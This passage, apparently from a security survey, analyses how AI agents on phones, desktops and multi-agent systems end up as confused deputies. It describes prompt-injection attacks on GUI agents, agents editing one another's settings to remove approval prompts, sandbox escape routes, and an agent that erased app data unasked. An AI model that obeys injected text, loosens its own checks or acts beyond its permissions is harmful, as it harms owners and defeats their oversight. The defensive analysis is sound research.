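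Those figures measure reading, and an agent may ignore an instruction it reads. In one demonstration, though, the agent AppAgent followed text that the researchers had planted. Its software passed the model's output to the computer's command line, which ran part of it as a command. This let an app confined to the phone cause an action on the computer. Passing the model's output to the computer strictly as data, much as parameterized queries do for databases, completely fixes the command-line fault.

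The demonstration also weakens the case for relying on the owner to supervise, since even an owner who watches the phone throughout cannot object to something invisible. Zhang and colleagues add that asking the owner to confirm risky actions is not enough, because the model usually classifies which actions are risky, using the same manipulated screen.

In another attack, a malicious app covered the messaging app WeChat with an imitation of its login page. All five agents entered the user's credentials in every trial. The malicious app needed accessibility access, which the owner has to turn on.

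### Channels that anyone can use

The remaining attacks target communication between the agent's parts. Android offered no dedicated interface for these frameworks, so their developers used tools meant for debugging and accessibility. Four of the five frameworks saved each screenshot in storage shared with other apps before copying it to the computer. An app with permission to use that storage could alter the image before it was copied, and did so in at least 19 of 20 trials for each framework. Three frameworks sent some or all of the text they typed as a broadcast, which any app could receive without a permission. The developers had assumed that only their own software would write to the screenshot files and receive the broadcasts. Android developers had made much the same mistake in 2011 with exported components and implicit intents.

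Zhang and colleagues propose sending screenshots straight to the computer without storing them on the phone. The fifth framework, MobA, already did this. Zhang and colleagues describe it as immune to tampering, although their summary table lists the attack only as less feasible. Comparing MobA with the other frameworks is the closest thing to a test of the repair, but they are different products, and nobody measured the same framework before and after the change.

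For typed text, they suggest either letting only apps signed by the same developer receive the broadcast or having the agent address the message to one named component. They don't report testing either defense, but both use standard Android features. Neither would stop an app with accessibility access from reading the text once it appears in a field, an attack that worked against all five frameworks.

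Protected channels guarantee that the model receives what was on the screen, but they don't protect against faint text, which really is there. Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing the contrast of screenshots before the model reads them, but expect this to help only partly. They know of no straightforward software fix for the hidden corners, though an agent could black them out.

### Ordinary posts, messages and file names

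An attacker may not need an app on the phone. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentHazard, a benchmark that tests whether agents are misled by content that strangers can legitimately publish, such as a product description, a message or a file name. The attacker in these tests cannot alter any app or see the agent's instructions. To ensure that every agent is given the same content, the benchmark uses a program on the phone that replaces text in a real app just before the agent reads the screen.

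The first version tested seven agents with three kinds of misleading text. A bare instruction misled them in 9.8% of cases on average. Text that also mentioned what the user was trying to do misled them in 24.8%, and text that people had written specifically for the situation misled them in 28.8%. The specially written text was best at making agents give up, which happened in 43.1% of the cases where that was the aim.

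The enlarged edition of *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average misleading rate of 42.0% across 122 tasks in 12 apps. The agents completed 30.8% of the tasks under normal conditions and 17.2% under attack. UI-TARS-1.5, the only commercial phone agent tested, was misled in just 8.8% of cases. This may be because it was trained specifically to operate screens, but one agent is not enough evidence to be sure.

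The researchers also gave models more than 3,000 fixed scenes from 33 commercial apps and asked for one action in each. The table shows how often three of the models chose the misleading action.

| Model | Text description of the screen | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6% | 50.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 11.5% | 16.6% | 24.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.2% | 18.6% | 11.3% |

The newer models were much harder to mislead. Adding the screenshot raised the rate for both GPT models, but Claude 4 Sonnet did about as well with text and the screenshot as with text alone.

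AgentHazard shows that strangers' text can steer an agent, but a misled agent is not always a confused deputy. The benchmark counts a wrong tap or an abandoned task as a successful attack, and neither necessarily uses a permission that the attacker lacks. In one case, however, an agent called Aria UI was supposed to delete a recipe when it read planted text saying that the task could not be done. It concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data without asking the user, which someone who writes a recipe title has no right to do.

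Liu and colleagues tried two defenses. A detector based on a small model flagged 98.3% of pop-up attacks but only 37.9% of the altered text, and it flagged 10.3% of unaltered screens. Training a model on examples of the attacks made it less likely to follow them, but it was still vulnerable.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

More recent results suggest that the low rates for newer models depend on using old attacks. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small open model, GUI-Owl-1.5, on 83 attacks in 12 apps. Templates reused from AgentHazard and a similar benchmark succeeded 6.8% of the time against Gemini alone and 8.0% when a second model helped it locate buttons. A program then watched each agent at work and revised the attack after each failure, for up to 15 attempts. Success rose to about 85% on all the agents, including GUI-Owl, which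 the templates had fooled 34.5% of the time.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change. The researchers had applied the templates to tasks they weren't written for, while the program could observe the agent directly. Also, 39 of the 83 attacks used a fake dialog box and counted as successful once the agent tapped "Accept", whether or not any harm followed. The other 44 used only planted text, and a program inspected the phone afterwards to see whether the attacker's goal had been reached. Against Gemini alone, the success rate of these text-only attacks rose from 10.6% to 81.8%. A determined attacker with a copy of the agent could therefore expect far more success than a fixed benchmark would predict.

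Jin and colleagues also found that when an expert chose in advance which screen to plant the attack on, the agents never reached that screen in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. A benchmark with fixed attacks would record the agents as safe on those tasks without having tested them. The owner may not notice a successful attack, because the agent may still finish the user's task. Gemini did so 68.1% of the time when the attack aimed to steal or change data and the task was one it could normally complete.

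### Agents that answer permission dialogs

Android shows permission dialogs so the owner can decide what an app may do. A screen agent that encounters one during a task can answer it on the owner's behalf. Felt and colleagues proposed a prompt for lending a permission, but they assumed that a person would answer it.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines how agents handle permission dialogs when nobody is attacking them. The researchers interrupted 67 ordinary phone tasks with dialogs at four levels of risk and recorded how GPT-5 and versions of Gemini, Doubao and Qwen responded in 1,072 trials. At the lowest level, the task needed the permission, as when a clock app asks to send notifications so that an alarm can ring. Requests at the other three levels ranged from minor conveniences to serious privacy risks, and the researchers judged that an agent should refuse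 them or ask the user. In one such request, a clock app asks for the microphone so that users can stop alarms by voice.

A separate experiment changed only the requesting app's name and kept the permission, the stated reason and the buttons the same. During a calendar task, the models granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from the Calendar app and in none of 32 when it came from a music app called PiMusic. During a music task, the difference almost disappeared, with 9 grants for Calendar and 12 for PiMusic. Gemini granted all eight of Calendar's requests during the music task, while GPT-5 granted none.

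Each model had only eight trials per condition, but a fall from 26 to 0 is too large to put down to chance. The app's name and the agent's task both clearly affected the decision. Both are reasonable to consider, but neither establishes that the app needs the permission. Different instructions made the models grant fewer unnecessary permissions, though not reliably, and sometimes made them refuse necessary ones. The researchers conclude that developers should consider separating the job of completing a task from that of approving permissions.

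### Structured calls between apps and assistants

Google and Apple also offer assistants a way to use apps without touching the screen. With AppFunctions, which arrived in Android 16, a developer declares a function such as "create a note" and the inputs it takes, and an assistant can call it directly. Apple's App Intents do a similar job for Siri, the Shortcuts app and Spotlight search. App Intents are different from Android's intents.

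A structured call solves the problem of the redirected tap because it names the target app and function, so it does not matter which app is in front. The assistant also does not have to search a screen full of other people's text for the right button. It still needs the screen for anything an app's developer has not declared.

Both systems restrict these calls. In Android 16, calling another app's functions requires a permission that only privileged system apps can hold, so an ordinary downloaded app can offer functions but cannot use those of other apps. Apple's operating systems run App Intents themselves, for example when the user speaks to Siri or starts a shortcut, and one app cannot directly call another's. A malicious app therefore cannot send a forged request directly, as it could to many Android components in 2011, and would have to influence the assistant instead.

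Android tells a called app which app made the call and how that app was signed, so a notes app can recognize a particular assistant. An App Intent receives its inputs from the system, and its developer can require an unlocked device or ask the user to confirm. But neither system gives the called app a record of whose words led to the call. If an assistant reads a malicious email and then asks the notes app for a private note, the request looks the same as one that the owner spoke aloud. The Android services that Gorski studied could likewise identify their immediate caller but not who was behind the call.

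## Agents that run under one user account on a computer

Unlike Android, which distinguishes one app from another, a desktop operating system normally treats a coding agent and a personal assistant from different companies as the same principal if both run under their owner's account.

### What the agents share

Both agents can open the owner's files. The University of Vermont warns users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the agent comes with no file restrictions configured. Claude Code can reach protected university data and authentication keys stored on the computer once a user approves a prompt or the agent runs a shell command (a text command to the operating system).

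Developers' tools often store keys and access tokens in ordinary files in the owner's home folder, and other systems accept these in place of a password. Web browsers store the cookies that keep the owner logged in to websites. An agent that controls the owner's browser does not need to copy the cookies, because the owner is already logged in.

Programs on one computer also provide services to each other through network ports or sockets, which are connection points for exchanging data. If a service accepts every connection from the owner's account, an agent can use it as freely as the owner's tools can. Each agent also keeps settings, such as a list of commands it may run without asking, in files that the owner's account can edit, so the other agents can edit them too unless something besides the account's permissions prevents it.

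Microsoft lists this kind of exposure among the risks of connecting agents to outside tools. Agents with the user's full privileges may leak credentials, and a compromised agent running without isolation can affect the user's whole session.

The owner may have intended the two agents to have different rights, and an outside service may have granted them different rights. Running both agents under one account can remove both of these differences.

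### An agent that used an editor's login

In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang reports a case from February 2026 that involved no attacker. Huang used a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, to run OpenClaw, an agent that works around the clock and takes instructions by chat message. The agent's job was to work on one project on the code-hosting site GitHub, so Huang gave it an access token for that project's repository alone. Huang also programmed on the same machine, connecting remotely with the editor VS Code.

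As a test, Huang asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository. The attempt failed while the editor was disconnected. Huang later reconnected the editor to work on something else and repeated the request. This time the agent copied the repository and listed its files, although nobody had changed the agent's token or settings.

The editor had made a credential helper available on the Pi. The helper supplies GitHub login details so the developer doesn't have to type them, and any program running under Huang's account could use it. When the agent ran Git, the standard program for copying repositories, Git got Huang's own access from the helper.

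The helper was the confused deputy. GitHub distinguished the agent's narrow token from Huang's login, but the Pi did not distinguish the agent from Huang, so the helper gave the agent Huang's wider access. This did no harm because Huang had asked for the copy. The helper would presumably have given the same access if text on a malicious web page had prompted the request.

Huang demonstrated this only once, on one machine, but the comparison is clear because only the editor's connection changed. A one-time review of an agent's permissions can miss the problem, since a review while the editor was disconnected would have found the agent confined to its one repository. Huang argues that developers designed such tools for short sessions with a person at the keyboard, and expects similar problems with other tools that forward logins for convenience.

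All of Huang's remedies have drawbacks. Huang identifies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, as the reason the helper was running. Signing out of Copilot means doing without it on that machine, and Huang shows no test of this remedy. Another remedy is to keep agents and programming work on separate machines. Connecting the editor less often shortens the exposure but doesn't end it. Huang thinks a real fix would require credential helpers to respect the boundaries between processes.

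### Agents that can change each other's settings

Huang's agent gained access that its owner did not know was available. An agent can also gain permissions that its owner deliberately withheld if it or another program can edit the file that records the agent's permissions.

Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, describes two findings by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Injected text could lead GitHub Copilot to change its own settings so that it stopped asking the user for approval. In September 2025, Rehberger reported that injected text could also lead coding agents on the same computer to change one another's configuration to remove restrictions.

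By then, according to Willison, sensible agents could no longer modify their own settings. This protects an agent's restrictions only if no other program is likely to loosen them. A second agent running under the same account does not follow the first agent's rules, and it can edit the first agent's settings file because the file's permissions allow the owner's account to do so.

Each developer could forbid its agent from editing any competing product's settings. But, as with Hardy's billing file, someone would have to add to the list of forbidden settings whenever a new agent appeared.

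Rehberger considered the attack very possible with the tools and defaults of the time. Willison responded that he should start running agents in a locked-down container, an isolated environment with its own files. This would protect the rest of the computer, but two agents in the same container could still edit each other's settings. Preventing that requires isolating the agents from each other or protecting their settings with something neither agent controls.

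### Clicks and project files from less trusted sources

A browser extension, a small program that adds functions to a web browser, has its own permissions even though the whole browser runs under one account. This makes extensions more like Android apps than desktop programs, and they can have the same faults as those apps. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the firm Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that any other installed extension could make Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

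Claude for Chrome waited for a click before it started one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether a person had clicked, so another extension could start a task by imitating the click. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and as critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then read data silently.

The developers had made almost the same assumption as the developers of Android's old Settings app, that a request could come only from their own screen. The only thing wrong with the request was its sender, since it started a task that Anthropic had written.

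Project files can also carry requests from strangers. A project folder may include its own settings for Claude Code, which are downloaded with the project. Claude Code's sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, before version 2.1.285 a user could forbid the agent to retry blocked commands outside the sandbox, but a project's settings could allow it again.

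The software had let a project's author make a decision that belonged to the user. Since the change, the user's refusal takes precedence. In several of Claude Code's modes, a retry outside the sandbox still needs approval, so the old behavior did not necessarily let a project run commands unnoticed.

### Separate accounts for agents

Operating systems already give people who share a computer separate accounts, and Microsoft has extended this to agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) states that an agent should have its own account, begin with few permissions and get more only when the user grants them. Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and works with files, runs under such an account, and so do the apps it starts. Users can share a folder with the agent as they would with a relative or coworker.

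The account makes the agent a separate principal, so Windows can deny it access to a file that the owner may open. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent also has its own workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. One agent's access does not automatically extend to another. An agent that follows injected text should therefore be unable to edit another agent's settings, unless those settings are in a folder that both may change.

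By default the agent can still use any app that the owner installed for all users and open folders that every account on the computer may open. It can also request access to six of the owner's personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. In later preview builds, Windows asks for consent by default, and the owner can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

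That choice covers all six folders, so an agent that needs one spreadsheet in Documents also gets access to Downloads, where files from strangers tend to arrive. If two agents are both allowed to write to Documents, one can leave text there that misleads the other. Separate accounts protect an agent's settings, but they don't make what it reads trustworthy. If a malicious document leads the agent to delete a file, Windows now attributes the deletion to the agent instead of the owner, but still doesn't attribute it to the document's author.

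Giving an agent its own user account also causes small inconveniences. Microsoft lists as a known issue that Windows does not sleep while the agent has an active conversation. Owners may also see a warning that someone else is still using the PC when they try to shut it down.

Huang's case suggests a larger drawback to giving an agent a separate account. That would probably have kept OpenClaw away from the credential helper, which programs under Huang's account could use. But Huang also used the agent to restart a research program in a terminal session under that account. A separate account would have blocked this routine task too, until Huang found another way to allow it.

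### Permissions that go to an app and all its tools

Many agents use tools supplied by separate programs. They connect to these programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data. The programs are called MCP servers, even when they run on the owner's computer. By default, Windows runs the MCP servers listed in its on-device registry under a separate agent account. Microsoft states that such a server has no direct access to the user's files, settings, credentials or open windows. It can still use the internet and its own files.

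When a server requests access to the owner's files, the permission goes to the host app, which is the program that the owner talks to and that uses the servers. Once the owner agrees, every server the app uses can reach those files. Someone who approves access for a spreadsheet tool might also be giving it to a tool that looks up train times.

This is ambient authority again, but held by the app instead of the account. The prompt records that the owner trusted the app with the files, but not which tool the owner meant to give access to them. A single careless or malicious server, perhaps one that misdescribes its own tools, could misuse the permission.

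Windows can run a server under a separate account only if the server is a packaged program with a verifiable identity, which excludes servers distributed as MCP bundles, another packaging format. A setting meant for testing lets these servers run with reduced protections, so developers who want containment have to repackage them.

Apple's macOS, like Android, manages some permissions separately for each app. When an app first tries to use the camera or open a folder such as Documents, macOS prompts the user and remembers the answer for that app. A user can therefore give different permissions to two agents that are separate apps. But macOS generally treats a program started from a terminal window as part of the terminal app, so several command-line agents may share the terminal's permissions.

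### Containers for Windows agents

A fully separate account is awkward for coding agents because they need the owner's projects and tools. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, an agent such as GitHub Copilot runs in the user's own session, but its tool calls and the code it generates can run in containers.

The containers come from a system called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that MXC became generally available in October 2026. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that a program may use, and Windows enforces the list while the program runs.

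Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the live server's configuration, but it may not edit that configuration, even if it decides that would finish the job faster. The rules are outside the agent's control, so it cannot grant itself more access.

That addresses the weakness Rehberger found, as long as the other agents on the computer can't change the rules either. An agent that runs under the owner's account without a container could still endanger the others if it can write to the files that store their permissions.

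Some types of container isolate an agent more than others. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation as a fast, lightweight boundary within the user's environment that restricts which files and network domains the agent can access. It suits coding agents because developers want quick responses. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it. Session isolation also gives the agent a separate account, desktop, clipboard and input devices, which makes it harder for another program to show the agent false screens or send it stray clicks.

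Agents that work through the screen need an interactive desktop, but Microsoft planned the initial release of session isolation for sessions without one. The company was also planning small virtual machines, which are simulated computers with a stronger boundary than process isolation. It said one reason was that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

Containment limits what a program can do, but the computer's logs may still not show who took an action. Microsoft plans to have Entra, its identity service, help distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, but that feature had not been released when MXC became generally available.

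### A sandbox around commands or around the whole agent

Claude Code's sandbox uses restrictions built into macOS and Linux. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, though the user can add others. Connecting to a new network domain requires approval. The same limits apply to every program the command starts.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox restricts both files and network access. A compromised agent could send the owner's keys to an attacker if its network access were not restricted. If only network access were restricted, the agent could use its file access to escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

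Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking the user about each one, which can make it more convenient to use. But the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, while MCP servers on the computer and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run with the user's full access. If a sandboxed command can't open a file, the agent may still be able to get the file's contents through an MCP server, which would then be acting as the deputy.

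The University of Vermont calls it the most common mistake to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Anthropic documents several other exceptions:

- If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside. Whether the user has to approve this depends on the mode and on earlier permissions.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise.
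- On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Microsoft's built-in Linux environment. A socket there lets Linux commands start ordinary Windows programs, and blocking it requires an optional component.

The Windows exception is another case of a local service acting for a program with fewer rights. The command cannot start the Windows program itself, but it can send a request to a service that can. The sandbox leaves this path open unless it restricts local sockets as well as files and domains.

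An owner can avoid most of these gaps by putting the whole agent inside a boundary, along with its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic describes several ways to do this.

| Environment | What separates the agent | What the agent can still reach | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | Operating-system limits on the whole agent | Folders and domains the user has allowed | Choosing them in advance, in a preview product whose settings format may change |
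| Container | An environment with its own files | Folders the user connects and any credentials inside | Preparing the environment and its network rules |
| Virtual machine | A separate operating-system kernel | Connected folders and any credentials inside | Setting up and running a second system |
| Cloud session | A virtual machine that Anthropic manages | The project and a list of allowed domains | A subscription and usually a linked GitHub account |

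The way cloud sessions handle GitHub access would have avoided Huang's problem. A separate program holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues credentials with limited scope for use inside it. The agent can work on the repository, but the virtual machine doesn't contain the broader login.

An agent can still do harm in any of these environments. If it can read private data and connect to the internet, it can leak the data, and if it can write to the project folder, it can alter code that the owner will later run. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed session that can write to Claude Code's configuration folders may leave behind permission rules or commands that take effect without a sandbox the next time the user starts the agent.

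This is the problem Rehberger described, except that a later session takes the place of the second agent. The sandbox runtime blocks the riskiest of these writes by default and leaves the user to block others. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects files that the agent creates during the session. On Linux it lists the protected files at launch and does not protect any created later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review what an unattended session has created.

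### Settings that only an administrator can change

An agent running under the owner's account may be able to loosen any restriction that the owner can loosen without administrator rights. Settings that only an administrator can change are meant to prevent this. On Windows, only an administrator can turn on agent accounts and workspaces, but doing so turns them on for everyone who uses the computer. In late 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of policies that let a company's administrators turn agent features on or off and choose looser rules for some groups, such as developers.

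According to Anthropic, when an organization's administrator forbids retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code similarly ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox. An administrator can also prevent Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable.

These controls apply only to the product that enforces them, so a rule in Claude Code does not restrict another company's agent on the same computer. Anthropic also says that the sandbox for shell commands is the only form of isolation that Claude Code itself enforces. A company that wants its developers to run the agent only in containers or virtual machines therefore has to enforce that with other tools.

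Administrator settings also restrict developers, because a tool that does not work in the sandbox may need an exception that they cannot grant themselves. The owner of a home computer is often also its administrator, so the protection depends on not giving the agent administrator rights and on noticing when it asks for them.

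## Requests passed from one agent to another

One agent can benefit from another's permissions by sending it a request, without needing to open its files or edit its settings. The second agent may carry out the request without checking whether the first is entitled to the action.

### A search agent that unlocks the front door

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated such an attack with AIOS, which runs AI agents much as an operating system runs apps, and AutoGen, a framework in which agents cooperate by exchanging messages. In their scenario, a homeowner installs a web browser from a third-party repository. The browser comes with a search agent that has a Google search tool. A lock agent on the same system has a tool that unlocks the front door.

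The search agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, tells it to have the door unlocked before each search. The homeowner cannot see this prompt. When the homeowner looks something up, the search agent asks every agent on the system for help with the door, and the lock agent unlocks it.

Ji and colleagues represent a message between agents as:

τ = (a₁, a₂, msg)

Here a₁ is the sender, a₂ is the recipient and msg is the text. The message has no field for the homeowner's original request, which was only for a web search, or for any limit on what the search agent may ask other agents to do. The lock agent acted as though the request had come from the homeowner. Android's old Settings app had a similar fault because it accepted requests from any sender.

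In this work, privilege escalation means any action beyond those needed for the user's request. If T_q is the smallest set of actions that fulfills request q, an agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action τ ∉ T_q. A web search doesn't require messaging the lock agent or unlocking the door, so both actions count as escalation. The definition can be applied without a record of who holds which permission, but only if T_q is known, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance.

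The formal condition from Siu and colleagues fits this case less well, because it requires a user who lacks a right that the agent has, and the homeowner is allowed to unlock the door. It fits only if the search agent, rather than the homeowner, counts as the requester.

Ji and colleagues found that text in search results could also lead a benign search agent to send the same kind of request. Whoever wrote the text would then be using the lock agent's permission through two agents whose developers meant no harm. In another of their examples, an agent that reads text messages on a phone finds an instruction to uninstall an app and forwards it to an agent that manages the phone's settings. Their defense blocks this with a policy that considers the path from the text message to the uninstall tool.

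The researchers also carried out proof-of-concept attacks on AutoGen without AIOS and on a version of another framework, MetaGPT, that runs on AIOS. Agents in the MetaGPT version send messages to specific recipients instead of broadcasting them, so banning broadcasts would not remove the fault. These attacks show that an agent can comply with such a request, but they don't measure how often it would.

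### How a read-only task can end in a payment

A longer chain makes it easier to see where a limit gets lost. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical path with six steps:

1. A user authorizes an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text requests something more, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
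4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task is read-only.
5. A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The service behind the tool confirms who is calling, but it cannot determine that an email led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had allowed.

The read-only limit stops applying at step 4. Until then, the untrusted text has affected only what the orchestrator intends to do, and an orchestrator that can only read email cannot make a payment. The finance agent can, so the final check passes, as it did at Tymshare. The finance agent has no reason to refuse because it isn't told that the user asked only for a summary.

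For a read-only limit to be dependable, software outside the finance agent's model must receive it and be able to refuse the payment. If the orchestrator just adds "this task is read-only" to its message, the limit works only if the model follows that sentence instead of the conflicting request beside it.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two records. In this case, a delegation record would trace permission from the user to the orchestrator and then to the finance agent, and a provenance record would trace information from the email to the orchestrator and then to the payment. With the delegation record alone, the payment might look like part of a job the user had started. The provenance record would show that a stranger's email prompted it. The software would have to check both records when the agent calls the tool.

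The first step is hard to record because someone who writes "summarize and send the report" states a goal and leaves the agent to work out which actions it requires. Unless the software turns that goal into explicit limits on actions, recipients and time, the orchestrator has nothing precise to pass on at step 4. Time matters because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a call that is proper at the start of a task may no longer be proper by the fiftieth step.

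### How readily agents accept each other's claims

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a false approval enters a chain of agents. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, a validator and an executor, in that order. The researcher and validator used gemma4:31b, a version of Google's open Gemma model. The supervisor and executor were ordinary programs that did not call a model. The executor could change a database built from the headers of 1,000 Enron emails.

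The researchers prepared 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each task three times in each condition of their main experiments. In one attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document that falsely stated, with a confidence score, that the task already had approval. The validator read the researcher agent's summary without being told where the claim came from.

The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks in 72 trials, even when the executor had no checks of its own. But it also blocked 59.3% of the safe tasks, because it often treated the false approval as a sign that something was wrong. An attacker could therefore have disrupted the work just by planting a false approval. In another set of trials, where the executor had its own checks, the validator blocked 49.1% of the safe tasks. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the model's judgment, since the added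 checks could not have made the validator approve more tasks.

In a further test, the same model removed claims of prior approval from the summary before the validator read it. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the share of unsafe tasks that the validator approved rose from zero to 4.2%, or three of 72 trials. The separate checks on the executor stopped those three. The false claims of approval had apparently served as a warning, so removing them made the validator less cautious.

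In a second attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. The executor carried out every unsafe task when its checks were off. This 100% rate shows the risk of an executor accepting an approval without checking the action itself. It doesn't measure how easily a model can be fooled, because the replacement program didn't use one.

These results come from one open model and one kind of false claim, so they do not show how the larger commercial models used in many assistants would behave. The door example also differs because the search agent made a plain request without claiming that anyone had approved it, which may give a model less reason for suspicion.

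A cautious model is also the only protection in some frameworks. *Delegation Without Trust* examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building groups of agents, and found that none limits by default what an agent may do with permissions it receives from another. The LangGraph finding comes from a test in which a scripted agent requested actions outside its task and the framework carried them out. The CrewAI and AutoGen findings come from inspecting the code that runs tools.

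Because the agent was scripted, this finding shows what happens after an agent makes an improper request, not how often a model would obey an instruction to make one. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, but they cite independent work that reached a similar conclusion about LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add the missing checks themselves.

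### How MCP passes a request to a tool

Developers could put some of these checks into the protocols that carry requests. The most widely used protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP software more than 400 million times a month, a number that had quadrupled during the year. The current specification dates from July 28, 2026.

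The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host, such as a coding agent, manages the model and keeps the conversation. For each server, it creates a client that communicates only with that server. The server offers tools and may run on the same computer or elsewhere. The lock agent's host, for example, could have a client connected to a server that controls the door.

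A tool call then works as follows:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
3. The host gives this information to the model, which selects a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
5. The server carries out the action and returns the result, which the host passes to the model.

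Since the July revision, each request also includes the protocol version and a list of features the client supports, and the client should identify itself too. None of these fields records whose words led the model to make the call. The door server would receive a request to unlock a particular door, but no indication that the request began with a search agent.

The Model Context Protocol is designed so that a server can't read the whole conversation or see what other servers do. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it also prevents the server from finding out that a web page or a stranger's email prompted a request. The host is in the best position to know, because it handles both the incoming text and the outgoing call.

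### Tool descriptions and hints

The host keeps servers apart, but the model reads all their tool descriptions together. In 2025, researchers found that one server's tool description could alter how a model used a tool from another server. The malicious description only has to be in the context when the model decides what to do. The malicious server does not have to contact the other one, and the owner does not have to call the malicious server's tool.

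Tool results can have the same effect. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent that could run code through a local tool received a malicious calendar entry through a calendar server. The project concludes that the risk depends on which tools the user combines in one session. A tool that searches email is much more dangerous if the agent can also read strangers' text and send data to the internet.

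Servers can attach annotations to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. If an annotation is missing, the default is to assume the worst. However, a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. According to the blog post, most clients trust a server once the user has chosen to install it. These clients can therefore be misled by false annotations from a malicious server that the user has installed.

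The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Its overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it also explains that "must" is a formal requirement only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case. The overview also says that the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself.

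Even if the host always asks for the owner's approval, the owner may not have enough information to decide. A prompt to unlock the front door shows what will happen, but not that the request came from a search agent, unless the host has kept that information and displays it.

### How MCP grants access over the internet

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another service. The program receives an access token, a string that it presents as proof of permission. The token has one or more scopes, such as permission to read files.

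Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the usual authorization sequence. A client contacts an MCP server without a token, and the server refuses the request and identifies the authorization server that can issue one. The client sends the user to that authorization server in a browser and specifies which MCP server it wants to use. After the user approves, the authorization server issues a token. The client includes the token in every later request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and was issued for that server.

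The last check prevents a server from accepting a token that a client obtained for a different service. It would not prevent the payment in the invoice example. Suppose the orchestrator has a read-only token for the mail server and the finance agent has its own token for the payment server. Both servers would work correctly: the mail server would limit the orchestrator to reading, and the payment server would accept the finance agent's token. Neither would enforce the rule that this task must not lead to a payment, because a scope applies to a service, not a task.

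A client's permissions can also grow as it works. If a token lacks a scope that an action needs, the server should identify the missing scope, and the client should then request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. This keeps the permissions that other operations still need, but a scope from an earlier task can remain available during a later one. This accumulation is the opposite of attenuation, in which each step passes on a narrower permission.

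The July revision made some mistakes with credentials less likely. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now store its registration credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them with another. It must also check the authorization server's identity if the response includes it. Servers should include it but are still not required to.

The revision also removed sessions, in which a server remembered earlier requests on the same connection. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the client a handle, a string that identifies the basket, to include in later calls. The specification states that, where users log in, "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server must check that the basket belongs to the caller.

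Without that check, naming a basket would be enough to use it, just as naming the billing file was enough at Tymshare. If a server has no login, a handle necessarily works like a password, because anyone who obtains it can use the basket. The specification recommends that such handles be hard to guess and expire.

### A proxy that uses one identity for all its clients

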